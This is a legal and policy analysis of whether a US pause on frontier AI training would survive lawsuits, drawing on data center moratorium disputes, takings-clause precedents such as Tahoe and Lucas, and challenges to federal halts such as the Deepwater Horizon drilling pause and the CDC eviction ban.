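The Nashville dispute began with a site of about 23 acres next to the city's zoo. DC BLOX, an Atlanta developer, bought it for $23 million in July 2026 and gave the city construction floor plans on 17 July. Four days later the council unanimously paused all data center permits until 1 December. At the same meeting, Nashville Scene reports, it also passed permanent rules that keep large data centers at least half a mile from places such as zoos.

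DC BLOX sued in federal court on 11 August. According to Techstrong IT, the company's main arguments were that it had a vested right to build under the old rules, that the city had violated its right to due process, and that the city had violated its right to equal protection by treating another pending data center application differently.

The US Constitution forbids state and local governments from taking away someone's property without due process of law, which usually means notice and a fair chance to be heard. Before a court looks at the notice or the hearing, a developer has to show that it had a property right to lose. An issued permit can be such a right, but hoping to get one is not enough.

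DC BLOX had trouble with this first step. In October the judge dismissed the suit, partly because the company was inconsistent about which type of property interest it claimed, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. The dismissal was without prejudice, so the company could refile. Byrom (2026), in *DC Blox Lawsuit Thrown Out By Judge, Preliminary Injunction Denied*, reports that it had 21 days to file a clearer version of some claims. The judge also refused a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the city's measures while the case continued. News accounts differ on how much of the suit survived. Akers, in *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro*, calls it "largely dismissed".

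The company could have difficulty with its claim. It owned the land, but the moratorium did not take the land away. Its lawsuit said that the city had changed the rules after the company secured the necessary permits, according to the Nashville Banner. Yet at a zoning hearing in December, its lawyer said, "We are not asking for a building permit", and argued that the company had a vested right to the old zoning. A company that already holds a permit has a stronger claim than one that has only applied for it, so a judge needs to know whether this company held one.

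The city's zoning administrator, Joel Hargis, had classified the project as a warehouse because the old code had no category for data centers and the building would mostly store computers. In a letter of 10 November, he agreed with the developer on the main point, that Tennessee law required the city to judge an application by the rules in force when the developer filed it. Courtney Johnston, a council member, objected that a developer "could draw a snowman on a piece of paper" and claim a vested right, according to Focal News' *Nashville Data Center Moratorium Lifts as Court and Zoning Hearings Converge* (2026).

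On 3 December the Board of Zoning Appeals unanimously decided that DC BLOX had no vested right. Focal News' *Metro Zoning Board Rejects DC BLOX Data Center Near Nashville Zoo* (2026) reports that the company's lawyer told the board the right vests when the company applies for the permit, while the zoo's lawyer said it vests when the city issues it. The city's success may not be final, because the company can appeal to a state court and a federal judge was due to hear arguments on 1 December about the dismissed lawsuit.

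The equal protection claim raises the same question as Minnesota's pawnshop case, whether a government may act because of one unpopular applicant. Nashville's pause covered every new data center, which helps the city, but letting another pending project through on easier terms, if officials did so, would be harder to defend. DC BLOX also has some reason to feel singled out because Mayor Freddie O'Connell has tried to acquire the site by eminent domain, the power to force a sale for public use. Other developers have made similar complaints in federal lawsuits around the country, according to Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process*.

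Unusually, Nashville had its permanent rules ready on the day its pause began, so it didn't need an extension when the pause expired on 1 December. AI legislators could also draft as many of the rules as they can before a pause starts, then use the pause for the work that requires one.

### Counties that backed down

In May 2026, Hill County, Texas, approved a data center moratorium of up to one year, apparently the first by a county in the state. On 27 May the developer RCM Hill sued for $100 million, and on 4 June the county commissioners voted unanimously to repeal the moratorium.

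The county's moratorium had a weak legal basis. San Angelo LIVE!'s *Texas County Rescinds Data Center Moratorium After $100M Lawsuit* (2026) explains that Texas cities have zoning powers, but counties generally cannot block development. RCM Hill, which had contracts to buy more than 800 acres, argued that the county had "exceeded its lawful powers". It also said the delay threatened its ability to meet the state's requirements for seeking a connection to the electricity grid.

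No judge decided whether Hill County had the power to impose the moratorium. The case was dismissed after the county repealed it, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums*. The repeal is therefore better evidence of the county's financial limits than of what the law allows. Even a one-in-ten chance of paying $100 million is an expected loss of $10 million, before legal fees, and a rural county might reasonably decide not to take that risk.

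The county's chief elected official, Shane Brassell, still considers the moratorium a success. He says some of the less desirable projects left and the county gained time to write a checklist for developers, which he thinks is on firmer legal ground. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but even a few weeks of uncertainty could plausibly put off a developer who had not yet spent much money.

Logan County, Illinois, changed course without a lawsuit. Its board approved a 12-month moratorium in May 2026 while Hut 8, a data center company, was planning a $5 billion project there. By early July the state's attorney, the county's elected prosecutor and legal adviser, had declared the moratorium invalid. The board was then on track to vote on the project as soon as August (Olsen, 2026, *Data center moratorium declared invalid*). The county could have avoided two months of confusion by getting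 a clear legal opinion before approving the moratorium.

States have broader powers than counties. Tom's Hardware reported in August that the Texas governor, Greg Abbott, had imposed a moratorium on data center approvals, although it was unclear whether this affected the Hill County project. A statewide moratorium stops developers from moving to the next county, but a governor who acts without the legislature still needs a law that allows the order.

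An AI pause would probably be a federal measure, and the federal government would not abandon it over a $100 million claim. The pause would still need a clear statute behind it. A state that tried to pause AI development by itself would be much more vulnerable to lawsuits, since the companies could afford to fight for years and the state's own lawyers might have doubts from the beginning.

### Training runs already under way

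The Lordstown and Nashville cases both depended on how far a developer must get before the old rules protect its project. An AI pause would raise the same question about training runs that had already started. American AI companies do not apply for a permit before training a model, so a company would have no filing date or permit to cite. It would have to point to the money it had spent, the chips it had rented or the weeks of training it had completed.

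A drafter could exempt training runs already under way, as Lordstown exempted data centers under construction. This would reduce lawsuits, but companies would hurry to start runs as soon as a pause looked likely. The exemption could also cover the most dangerous model, if that model prompted the pause.

A better option might be a cut-off date before the law passes, such as the day a legislator introduces the bill. Companies could finish training runs begun before that date unless a regulator found a specific danger, but would have to stop any later ones. Stopping also does less damage to a training run than to a construction project, because developers regularly save copies of the model and can resume from the latest one, whereas a half-finished building may deteriorate. The company would still lose money on idle chips, and its rivals might catch up.

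If Congress required licences for large training runs, disputes about filing dates would arise again. Congress should then specify whether applying for a licence gives a company any protection from a pause, and whether a pause can suspend a licence already issued. Nashville's zoning administrator and zoning board disagreed about a very similar question, and the city is still in court.

Lawsuits may also take longer than the pause. Bristolville went to the Ohio Supreme Court in November 2025 and got a decision about 11 months later, with a ban or moratorium in place the whole time. The Imperial County freeze lasted about three months before the judge's ruling. If an AI pause had a first term of 90 days, the important legal fight would be over a preliminary injunction in the first few weeks.

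To get a preliminary injunction against a pause, a company generally has to show that it is likely to win and that it would suffer harm that money could not repair while the case was pending. AI companies might find it easier than property developers do to show such harm. A delayed data center mostly costs its owner money, but an AI company could say that it would permanently lose its lead over competitors. The government might have to defend its evidence and legal authority within days of announcing a pause, so it would want both ready on the day of the announcement.

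## When would a pause require the government to pay compensation?

An AI company that could not get a pause suspended could still sue for compensation. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation", and it binds the states as well as the federal government. The Supreme Court explained in 1960 that the clause keeps the government "from forcing some people alone to bear public burdens" that the whole public should share.

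Plaintiffs in a takings suit normally seek money, so the measure usually stays in force during the case. Claims against the federal government start in the Court of Federal Claims, a specialised court. Landlords sued there for compensation over the federal ban on evictions during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to Jenner & Block's *Federal Circuit Denies Rehearing in Takings Case on Eviction Moratorium*.

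Under current law, the government would probably owe no compensation for a pause that stopped training for some months but let companies keep serving customers. It would be more likely to owe compensation if the chips had to sit idle for years, and much more likely if officials took over the machines or published a company's secrets.

### Seizing property and restricting its use

Judges are strictest about physical takings. If the government seizes property, or forces the owner to let others occupy it, it has to pay even if it takes very little and has excellent reasons. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take 50% of the stock of major AI companies. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, replied that seizing half of a business is a taking, just as seizing half of a house would be.

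A pause would leave owners with their stock, chips and models but restrict what they could do with them. The Supreme Court first recognised in 1922 that a restriction alone can require compensation, when Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in a coal-mining case that regulation can go "too far". Lawyers call a restriction that goes too far a regulatory taking.

The simplest case for compensation is a total loss of value. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the government must generally compensate an owner when a regulation leaves land with no economically beneficial use. David Lucas had paid $975,000 in 1986 for two lots near a South Carolina beach, where he planned to build houses. Two years later the state banned permanent homes on that land. A trial judge found that the ban had made the lots worthless and ordered the state to pay about $1.23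 million.

The government doesn't have to pay for a total loss if property or nuisance law already prohibited the use. The justices gave the example of a nuclear power plant found to sit on an earthquake fault. Officials could order the owner to remove it without paying, even if the land had no other productive use. They could also destroy a building without paying to stop a fire from spreading. But a legislature can't avoid paying just by declaring a use harmful, since it could declare almost any use harmful.

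The total-loss rule is very narrow. An owner who loses 95% of the land's value doesn't qualify and has to rely on a looser test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), in which the Court let the city block an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. Judges applying that test weigh three factors:

- The economic impact on the owner.
- How far the rule upsets "investment-backed expectations", meaning what the owner could reasonably count on when putting money in.
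- The character of the government's action. A general rule that protects public safety counts in the government's favour, and anything resembling a seizure counts against it.

The test has no fixed weights and no percentage loss at which the government must pay. Courts have let some very large losses go uncompensated. In 1915 the Supreme Court upheld a Los Angeles ordinance that closed a brickyard, although by the owner's figures it cut the land's value by more than 92%, from about $800,000 for brickmaking to no more than $60,000 for any other use.

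### Lake Tahoe's 32 months

Owners around Lake Tahoe tried to use the total-loss rule against a temporary freeze. The planning agency's first moratorium, Ordinance 81-5, ran from 24 August 1981 to 26 August 1983. The second, stricter one, Resolution 83-21, ran from the next day to 25 April 1984. Together, they stopped virtually all building on much of the most sensitive land for 32 months. An association representing about 2,000 owners sued, as did about 400 owners of vacant lots, most of whom had bought their lots to build a retirement or holiday home.

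The trial judge thought the owners clearly lost under *Penn Central*. People in the area typically waited 25 years between buying a lot and building on it, and the owners had offered no specific evidence of what each had lost. The judge also found that almost everyone around the lake had known in the late 1970s that a crackdown was coming. But the judge ruled for the owners under *Lucas*, because for a while they could make no economic use of their land. An appeals court reversed the *Lucas* ruling, and the owners took only the total-loss argument to the Supreme Court.

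They argued that owning land means owning it over time, so a judge can consider the 32 months separately. The owners had lost everything during that period, they said, so the government should pay for it.

The US Supreme Court rejected this argument in 2002 by six votes to three. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that the argument is circular, because defining the property by the length of the restriction makes every restriction a total loss. Even an ordinary wait for a building permit would then be a taking. Judges have to consider "the parcel as a whole", including the years after the freeze. On this view, a temporary ban cannot make land worthless, because the value comes back when the ban ends. The lots had also kept some value during the freezes, when the US Forest Service bought 454 of them at average prices between about $19,000 and $41,000.

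The majority also worried that if every moratorium required compensation, officials might rush their plans, or abandon moratoria and bring back the "race of diligence". A moratorium that covers a whole region is also less likely to single out a few people.

The majority said that freezes of more than a year may deserve special skepticism, but this did not change the result. The trial judge had found 32 months reasonable for such a difficult plan, and Stevens left it to state legislatures to set fixed time limits. The majority treated length as one factor among several, and said that the answer to whether a moratorium is a taking is neither "yes, always" nor "no, never". In a footnote, it conceded that these owners might have had a good claim under *Penn Central*, but they had not pursued it.

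The Court also did not decide whether the government owes compensation when officials adopt one freeze after another. The owners had raised this "rolling moratoria" theory, but the Court had not agreed to hear it. A company could well raise it again against a 90-day AI pause that the government had renewed eight times.

Chief Justice William Rehnquist dissented, joined by Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas. He said the ban had lasted nearly six years, because a court order and then a new plan had kept the owners from building after April 1984. He pointed out that the "permanent" ban in *Lucas* had lasted less than two years, so the majority was relying on whether a ban was labeled temporary or permanent. He also argued that if the government had leased the lots for six years, it would have paid rent, as it did for property it used during the Second World War.

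Thomas, in a separate dissent that Scalia joined, thought the land's future value should affect how much compensation the owners got, not whether there was a taking. He called the promise that the value would return "cold comfort" and quoted the economist John Maynard Keynes: "In the long run we are all dead." His objection applies much more strongly to computer chips than to lakeside land, because chips lose value as they age.

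### Repeal does not cancel the bill

If a judge finds that a pause was a taking, the government owes money for the time the pause was in force, even if Congress later repeals it. The Supreme Court established this in *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles* (1987), which began when a county banned building on a church's flood-prone campground. The justices held that once a regulation has taken all use of a property, the government must pay for the period of the taking, whatever it does afterwards.

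The church itself received no compensation under the rule. The Supreme Court had only assumed that there was a taking, and when the case returned to California, the judges there decided that the county's restriction, which had lasted more than six years, was not one. The justices had also said that safety rules and the normal delays in getting permits or changing zoning might not count as takings.

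*First English* sets out what the government owes after a temporary taking, and the Tahoe decision makes such a taking hard to prove. A legislature that ended an AI pause early would reduce the compensation the government might owe but could not eliminate it.

### Later cases that favour owners

Since 2002 the Supreme Court has sided with property owners in several cases that bear on a pause. In *Arkansas Game and Fish Commission v. United States* (2012), federal engineers had released water from a dam, repeatedly flooding a state wildlife area and killing its trees. The justices held that the flooding could be a taking even though it was temporary. The decision is consistent with the Tahoe case, but it means the government can't defend a pause simply by pointing to its end date.

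In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court found a physical taking where a federal price-support programme required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop. It held that movable property has the same protection against seizure as land, which matters for AI because chips are movable property too.

*Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) expanded what counts as a physical taking. California had let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Court held that even this temporary access took the farmers' right to keep people out, so California had to pay for it. Inspectors checking on an AI pause would also need to enter private data centers. The Court made an exception for reasonable health and safety inspections that the government requires as a condition of a licence or permit, so AI inspections would be less likely to require compensation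 if Congress also required a licence for large training runs.

The Federal Circuit, a federal appeals court, then applied *Cedar Point* to a national moratorium in *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2024). In September 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, had stopped landlords from evicting tenants who could not pay their rent. The order and its extensions lasted nearly a year. Two of the three judges held that landlords could sue for a physical taking, even assuming that the agency had no legal power to issue the order. The government argued that it had only regulated the relationship between landlord and tenant, as in a 1992 Supreme Court case about rent control at mobile-home parks. The majority replied that the park owners in that case could still evict people for not paying.

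The *Darby* ruling reversed an early dismissal, which let the landlords continue their case but awarded them nothing. The full court refused on 6 June 2025 to reconsider the ruling, according to Duane Morris' *Landlords Can Pursue Takings Claims Against U.S. Government for COVID-Era Eviction Moratorium* (2025). Law360's *Fed. Circ.'s Eviction Ban Ruling a Big Win for Landlords* reports that Judge Timothy Dyk, who dissented, warned that the "specter of takings liability" would change how agencies weigh their actions. An agency considering an emergency AI pause would surely ask its lawyers about *Darby*.

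I think the answer would usually be reassuring, though,

 because a halt on training puts no unwanted guest in anyone's data center. The landlords had to go on housing people they wanted to remove. An order that made a company run government experiments on its chips, or keep serving customers it wanted to drop, would be much closer to *Darby*.

The Supreme Court has not moved further in this direction in 2026. On 2 March it declined to review a decision that treated a claim over the government's redirection of water as a regulatory taking rather than a physical one. The Washington Legal Foundation objects in *United Water Conservation District v. United States* (2026) that this classification greatly reduces the owner's chance of being paid. In June the Court also declined to hear a dispute over increasingly restrictive zoning in the Florida Keys, as Bolado reports in *High Court Won't Hear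 Florida Takings Case* (2026). These refusals set no precedent and leave the existing rules in place.

Those rules may be less secure than they look. In *Cornerstones and Keystones*, Wolf (2026) gives six examples to argue that the current Court has been overruling takings precedents by stealth, by ignoring or neutralising essential language in them. None of the six justices in the Tahoe majority is still on the Court. Congress could reasonably rely on Tahoe for a pause of a few months, but relying on it for a pause of several years would be risky, because the decision may not survive.

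### The Ohio earthquake wells

The most useful recent court case on whether an AI pause would require compensation involves AWMS, a company that leased 5.2 acres near Niles, Ohio, in 2011 to inject fracking wastewater underground. It spent about $5.6 million on two wells and began full operations in mid-2014. Within months, after two small earthquakes nearby, the state suspended both wells. It soon let one restart, but the other stayed shut until May 2021.

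AWMS said it had lost more than $13.2 million. A lower court put the loss at between $201,150 and $359,573, less than 3% of the company's figure, but still ordered the state to begin proceedings to pay. All seven justices of the Ohio Supreme Court reversed that order in *State ex rel. AWMS Water Solutions, L.L.C. v. Mertz* (2026). They later refused to reconsider, according to Business Journal Daily's *Ohio Supreme Court Declines to Reconsider Injection Well Ruling*.

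The justices applied the three *Penn Central* factors. The economic loss was real but far smaller than AWMS claimed. On expectations, the company had known that injection wells can cause earthquakes, had told its investors in writing that the state might shut its wells if they did, and had drilled without testing for faults. On the character of the order, the state was protecting public safety and did not have to wait for a catastrophic earthquake before acting.

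People at AI companies have given similar warnings, most clearly in Anthropic's June 2026 report and the July statement on pacing. A company that bought chips after those warnings would have trouble arguing that it could not have foreseen a pause. Its argument would be stronger for chips it bought in 2022, before the first well-known call for a pause.

The government's case would still be weaker than Ohio's in two respects. First, AWMS was in a heavily regulated business and needed a state permit for each well, whereas AI developers need no permit to train a model. Second, nobody disputed that the wells had caused the earthquakes. A government pausing AI might be able to cite an incident like the Hugging Face breach, but much of its case would be about models that did not exist yet.

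Relying on expectations is also somewhat circular. If talk of a pause lowers them, officials could reduce the compensation the government would later owe just by threatening to regulate. Justice Anthony Kennedy acknowledged this problem in his separate opinion in *Lucas*, where he wrote that judges had to tolerate some circularity but that expectations should rest on objective rules and customs. By that standard, a statute or a licence condition would count for much more than an open letter.

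The nearest precedent for a federal halt to a whole industry is from the Second World War. In 1942 the government ordered nonessential gold mines to close to free miners and equipment for more urgent work. The owners sued, and in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) the Supreme Court held that the government owed them nothing because it had not taken over the mines or used them. The ruling suggests that a pause might not require compensation, although the justices relied heavily on the fact that the country had been at war.

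### What an AI developer owns

Chips are personal property, meaning property other than land and buildings. In *Lucas*, the U.S. Supreme Court remarked that an owner of such property should know that "new regulation might even render his property economically worthless", citing a 1979 case in which it had upheld a ban on selling eagle feathers. This remark is the government's best answer to a company that says its chips have become worthless. But the Court qualified it, saying that it applies "at least" where the property's only productive use is to be sold or made for sale. A developer uses its chips rather than selling them, so it could argue that the remark does not cover them.

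Data centers are land and buildings, so the total-loss rule applies to them in full. The rule would rarely help their owners, because a data center that cannot be used to train models can still serve customers or store data. Only an order to close the building completely would come close to a total loss, and even then the owner might be able to sell it.

Model weights, the numerical settings that training produces, are harder to classify. According to *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026), they lack the human authorship that copyright requires, so companies protect them mainly as trade secrets. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be private property under the Takings Clause. In that case, pesticide makers had given the Environmental Protection Agency confidential data to register their products. For the years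 when the law promised secrecy, the agency could not use one company's data to approve a competitor's product without compensating the company that supplied it.

A pause on training would leave the weights secret and in the company's hands. They would lose value if foreign rivals caught up, but they would still be secret. The risk of owing compensation comes from the checks that go with a pause, because inspectors or outside evaluators could permanently destroy the secret by publishing details of how a model works. As Musser recounts, an appeals court struck down an entire Massachusetts law that would have made tobacco companies disclose their ingredients, but the two judges in the majority disagreed on why. One saw a total loss, while the other thought the total-loss rule applied only to land and used the *Penn Central* test instead.

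Elon Musk's xAI made this argument in December 2025, when it sued California over a law requiring developers to publish general information about their training data. A federal judge refused to block the law in March 2026, because xAI had not shown that such general disclosures threatened any trade secret. xAI appealed. A law requiring more detailed disclosures would be easier to challenge.

A drafter can reduce this risk fairly easily. Musser suggests stating clearly when the government may publish what companies submit, and sending compensation disputes to arbitration first. The entire Massachusetts law was struck down because it had no way to compensate anyone, while the pesticide law, which had one, survived.

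Contracts are the weakest basis for a claim. A developer may have promised a customer a better model by spring, or signed a five-year lease on chips that it can no longer use for training. Judges usually treat such losses as side effects. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a buyer lost a valuable contract for steel when the government requisitioned the steelmaker's output during the First World War. The Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the contract without taking it. Two years later, in a case that the Federal Circuit discusses in *Darby*, the Court refused to compensate a family for the business they lost when the government took their land. A company would probably find it hardest to get compensation for losing its lead over competitors, which may be its most valuable loss in a pause.

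### A worked example: one cluster, two pauses

The first option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary pause on improving frontier models' capabilities. The example below applies such a pause to a single cluster of chips. All the numbers are invented.

A developer buys a training cluster that will be useful for five years, and a pause begins on the day it opens. Training on the cluster is worth $100 million a month, or $6 billion over the five years. If the developer can't train, it can use the chips to serve customers, which is worth $70 million a month, while leaving them idle is worth nothing.

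The developer loses $30 million a month if it can still serve customers, and the full $100 million if the chips sit idle. But chips are worth most when they are new, because better ones keep arriving, so the last column assumes that 40% of the cluster's value comes in the first year and 25%, 17%, 11% and 7% over the next four years.

| Pause | Loss if value is spread evenly | Loss if early years are worth more |
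|---|---|---|
| 6 months, customer service allowed | $180 million (3%) | $360 million (6%) |
| 6 months, chips idle | $600 million (10%) | $1.2 billion (20%) |
| 3 years, customer service allowed | $1.08 billion (18%) | $1.48 billion (25%) |
| 3 years, chips idle | $3.6 billion (60%) | $4.92 billion (82%) |

The developer would almost certainly get no compensation for a six-month pause during which it could still serve customers. Leaving its chips idle for six months would cost it much more, but a loss of 10% or 20% is still small for a *Penn Central* case. The loss from a three-year pause with customer service allowed is also smaller than losses courts have left uncompensated, although the pause would last well beyond the one year after which the *Tahoe* majority thought judges might become skeptical.

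A developer whose chips sat idle for three years would have a serious claim. It could not count on winning, because even an 82% loss is smaller than that of the brickyard owner, who was not compensated. But the Tahoe majority's main reason for refusing payment would no longer apply. A landowner gets the whole lot back after a freeze, with all its future use intact, while this developer would get back a cluster with only its last two and least valuable years left.

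A cluster that had already run for three years when the three-year pause began would lose an even larger share of its value. On the even spread, it would have $2.4 billion of value left, and if the chips sat idle, all of that would be gone before the pause ended. The developer would call this a total loss under *Lucas*, and the government would cite the remark about personal property in reply. No Supreme Court decision settles who would win. If the government let the cluster serve customers, the loss would be $720 million, or 30%, and the developer could no longer claim a total loss.

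The $70 million is the least certain of these numbers. If every developer switched its training chips to serving customers at once, prices would fall, perhaps by a lot. At $30 million a month, the three-year loss with serving customers allowed would rise from 18% to 42% on the even spread. Letting developers serve customers would still help the government in court, but less than it first appears.

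The percentages also depend on what the judge compares the loss with. The justices admitted in a footnote to *Lucas* that their rule does not make this clear. A loss of $3.6 billion is 60% of the cluster's value, but only 0.36% of the value of a company worth $1 trillion. The developer would want the judge to compare the loss with the cluster alone, while the government would want to include everything the company used along with it.

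If the developer won, the judge would still have to decide how much the lost months were worth. The Ohio case suggests that a court may not accept a company's own estimate. More recently, in *Pung v. Isabella County*, the Supreme Court held that compensation after a tax sale should start from the price at a fair auction rather than a higher "hypothetical" market value, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That Taxpayers Are Not Entitled To Receive* (2026). The Court relied on the history of tax sales, so the ruling may not apply to chips. But a developer would probably do better to claim the market rent for its cluster than the profits it expected from an untrained model.

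Congress could also pay compensation without waiting for a lawsuit. During the eviction moratorium, it provided more than $46 billion in emergency rental assistance, most of it meant to ultimately reach landlords. The Federal Circuit remarked that if the money had reached the unpaid landlords, they might have had little left to sue over. For the hypothetical cluster, full payment for six idle months would cost $600 million. If the owner agreed, the government could spend that money on renting the chips and use them for the safety research the pause was meant to allow.

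## Who has the legal power to order an AI pause, and what else could void it?

A company that proves a pause unlawful gets it cancelled, rather than the money it would get for winning a takings case. American judges have blocked federal halts mainly because no law gave officials the power to order them or because officials explained them badly. An agency can fix a bad explanation in weeks, but it needs Congress to grant a power it lacks.

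### The drilling halt that came back after 20 days

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and caused an enormous spill. On 28 May the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, suspended new deepwater drilling for six months. The order stopped work on 33 wells and froze new permits. Hornbeck, which runs supply ships for the rigs, sued along with about 40 other companies. On 22 June, in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2010), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana blocked the suspension.

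Salazar could cite a law that let the secretary suspend offshore operations that threaten serious harm to people or the environment. But the judge relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions and requires courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Under this test, an agency must look at the relevant evidence and show a rational connection between it and the agency's choice. The agency fails if it ignores an important part of the problem or gives reasons that contradict its own evidence. Judges may not substitute their own policy for the agency's, but they consider only the record the agency had when it decided, so government lawyers can't add better reasons later.

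The record behind Salazar's halt was weak. His safety report discussed the dangers of drilling in more than 1,000 feet of water, but the halt began at 500 feet. The report did not estimate how long the new safety measures would take, so nothing explained why the halt should last six months. Its evidence was about one rig, and the judge asked, "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" Nothing showed that Salazar had considered suspending rigs individually until each met the new rules. Worst of all, the report's summary said that seven outside experts had reviewed its recommendations, but five of them had never agreed to a six-month halt.

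The Center for Progressive Reform's *Judge's Injunction Blocking Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling Discounts Statutory Intent* (2010) objects that the judge paid too little attention to the emergency and to Congress's express wish that drilling stop when necessary. The judge may reasonably be criticized for applying the test too strictly, but the government misdescribed an expert review, which would have hurt its case before almost any judge.

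On 12 July Salazar replaced the order with one that was the same "in scope and substance" but gave fuller reasons and more evidence, according to appeals judge Southwick's opinion in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2013). The Fifth Circuit's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2010) then dismissed the government's appeal over the first order as moot, over a strong dissent. Salazar lifted the second halt on 12 October, a few weeks early, so no appeals court decided whether either halt was lawful. The trial judge held the department in contempt and awarded the companies about $530,000 in costs, but the appeals court reversed that ruling. The injunction had barred officials from enforcing the first order but not from writing a second. Legal Planet's *Fifth Circuit reverses Gulf of Mexico moratorium contempt ruling* (2012) explains that the injunction rested on procedural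 flaws, which a new order could fix.

Drilling permits stayed scarce after the halts ended. In *Ensco Offshore Co. v. Salazar* (2011), the same trial court granted an injunction against the permit delays. These delays were the federal version of the undeclared moratorium that Oregon forbids.

A government that paused every AI company after the Hugging Face breach would face the judge's question about airplanes, because the models involved belonged only to OpenAI. It could answer by citing Amodei, who wrote in September that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Officials would need to add those incidents to the record before issuing the order. They would also need to explain the compute threshold, the length of the pause, and why pausing only OpenAI would not be enough.

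### The eviction moratorium and the major questions doctrine

The federal eviction moratorium would have failed even if the government had given better reasons for it. In March 2020, Congress banned some evictions for 120 days, but it did not renew the ban when it ran out. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) then issued a wider ban on its own authority. Congress extended the CDC's order once, by a month, and the agency extended it three more times.

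The agency relied on a 1944 law that lets it make regulations it judges necessary to stop disease from spreading between states. The law lists examples, such as fumigation and pest extermination, and ends with "other measures". In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the law almost certainly did not let the agency ban evictions. The Court reasoned that the listed measures attack disease directly, whereas an eviction spreads it between states only if the tenant moves to another state while infected.

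The majority added that even if the wording were ambiguous, the order was too broad for that wording to justify it. Under the major questions doctrine, Congress has to "speak clearly" when it gives an agency powers of vast economic and political significance. To show the order's significance, the majority noted that it covered at least 80% of the country and that between 6 and 17 million tenants were at risk of eviction. The majority also noted that no earlier regulation under the 1944 law had come close to this size, and that a landlord who broke the order could face a $250,000 fine and a year in jail.

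A drafter has to plan for the majority's view, though Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent made some good points. The law plainly allows quarantines, which restrict people more than a limit on evictions does. Health officials in New York had blocked evictions of influenza patients in 1920, and Congress had cited the 1944 law when it extended the CDC's order.

Only Congress could have avoided this flaw, with one sentence authorising the moratorium by name in either of the relief laws it passed in 2020. The justices gave a warning in June 2021, when Justice Brett Kavanaugh cast the fifth vote to leave the moratorium in place because it had only weeks to run, but agreed that it was unlawful. It expired on 31 July, the CDC reimposed it three days later, and the Court ended it on 26 August.

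A pause on frontier AI would clearly be a major question, since it would restrict companies worth around $1 trillion each. An agency that tried to impose one under a general law about commerce, consumer protection or national security would probably lose in court for the same reason the CDC did.

### The gas export pause

In the third case, the government's power to pause was doubtful and its explanation was poor. Companies need the Energy Department's approval to export liquefied natural gas to most countries. On 26 January 2024, the department stopped deciding applications to export to countries without a U.S. free trade agreement while it updated its studies of the economic and environmental effects. Sixteen states sued. On 1 July, in *Louisiana v. Biden* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana blocked the pause.

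Under the Natural Gas Act, the department must approve an export application unless it finds that the export would be against the public interest, and it must complete proceedings expeditiously. The judge accepted that the department could update its studies, but it had done so several times since 2012 and had always kept deciding applications in the meantime.

The department had also contradicted itself. In July 2023 it rejected a petition from environmental groups to stop approvals during a policy review, finding no factual or legal basis for doing so. Six months later it stopped approvals without explaining what had changed. The states also complained that the pause had no end date and that the department hadn't asked for public comment. The judge agreed that the pause was a rule, which normally requires a comment period.

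The department could have avoided the worst of this by explaining its change of mind, setting an end date and continuing to decide applications one at a time. The pause would have been weaker, but the statute may not have allowed a stronger one. The ruling was preliminary and came from a single trial judge who used unusually heated language, so it is much weaker authority than the Supreme Court's eviction decision.

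The ruling also changed little at first. *US district court lifts 'pause' on LNG export permits* (Paul, 2024) reports that the order did not require the department to approve anything or set a date for decisions. Axios' *Biden's LNG limbo ... is now in limbo* (2024) quotes a lawyer pointing out that "expeditious" is not a deadline.

AI developers would gain much more from an injunction than gas exporters or oil companies did. Gas exporters still needed a permit after they won in court. Oil companies had little reason to resume drilling during the 20 days between the two halts, because officials had told them that another halt was coming. AI companies need no permit and could resume training within hours. A badly explained AI pause might therefore lose all its effect on the day a judge blocked it, even if the government had a better version ready three weeks later.

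### Five legal bases for an AI pause

| Basis | What it could stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Act of Congress | Training anywhere in the United States | Hard to pass quickly, and a later Congress can repeal it |
| Agency order under existing law | Exports of chips and some technology, but probably not domestic training | Major questions doctrine |
| Emergency powers | Some foreign transactions, and perhaps some uses of scarce supplies | Congress wrote these laws for other purposes |
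| State law | Training inside the state, and perhaps sales there | Companies can move the work, and Congress can override the state |
| Voluntary agreement | Whatever the companies agree to stop | Nobody can enforce it, and it may break antitrust law |

An act of Congress is by far the strongest legal basis for a pause. Congress can regulate frontier AI because it is plainly interstate commerce, and the arbitrary-and-capricious test does not apply to Congress. If Congress wrote the threshold, start date and length into the statute, a company would need a constitutional objection to challenge them.

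A condition-triggered pause is more exposed to legal challenge, because somebody has to decide that the condition has occurred. If an agency decides, a court will review its decision much as one reviewed Salazar's. The statute should at least settle who has the power to order a pause. For example, it could authorize the Secretary of Commerce to order developers to suspend training runs above a published compute threshold for up to 90 days, if the Secretary first finds in writing that continued training poses a specified danger.

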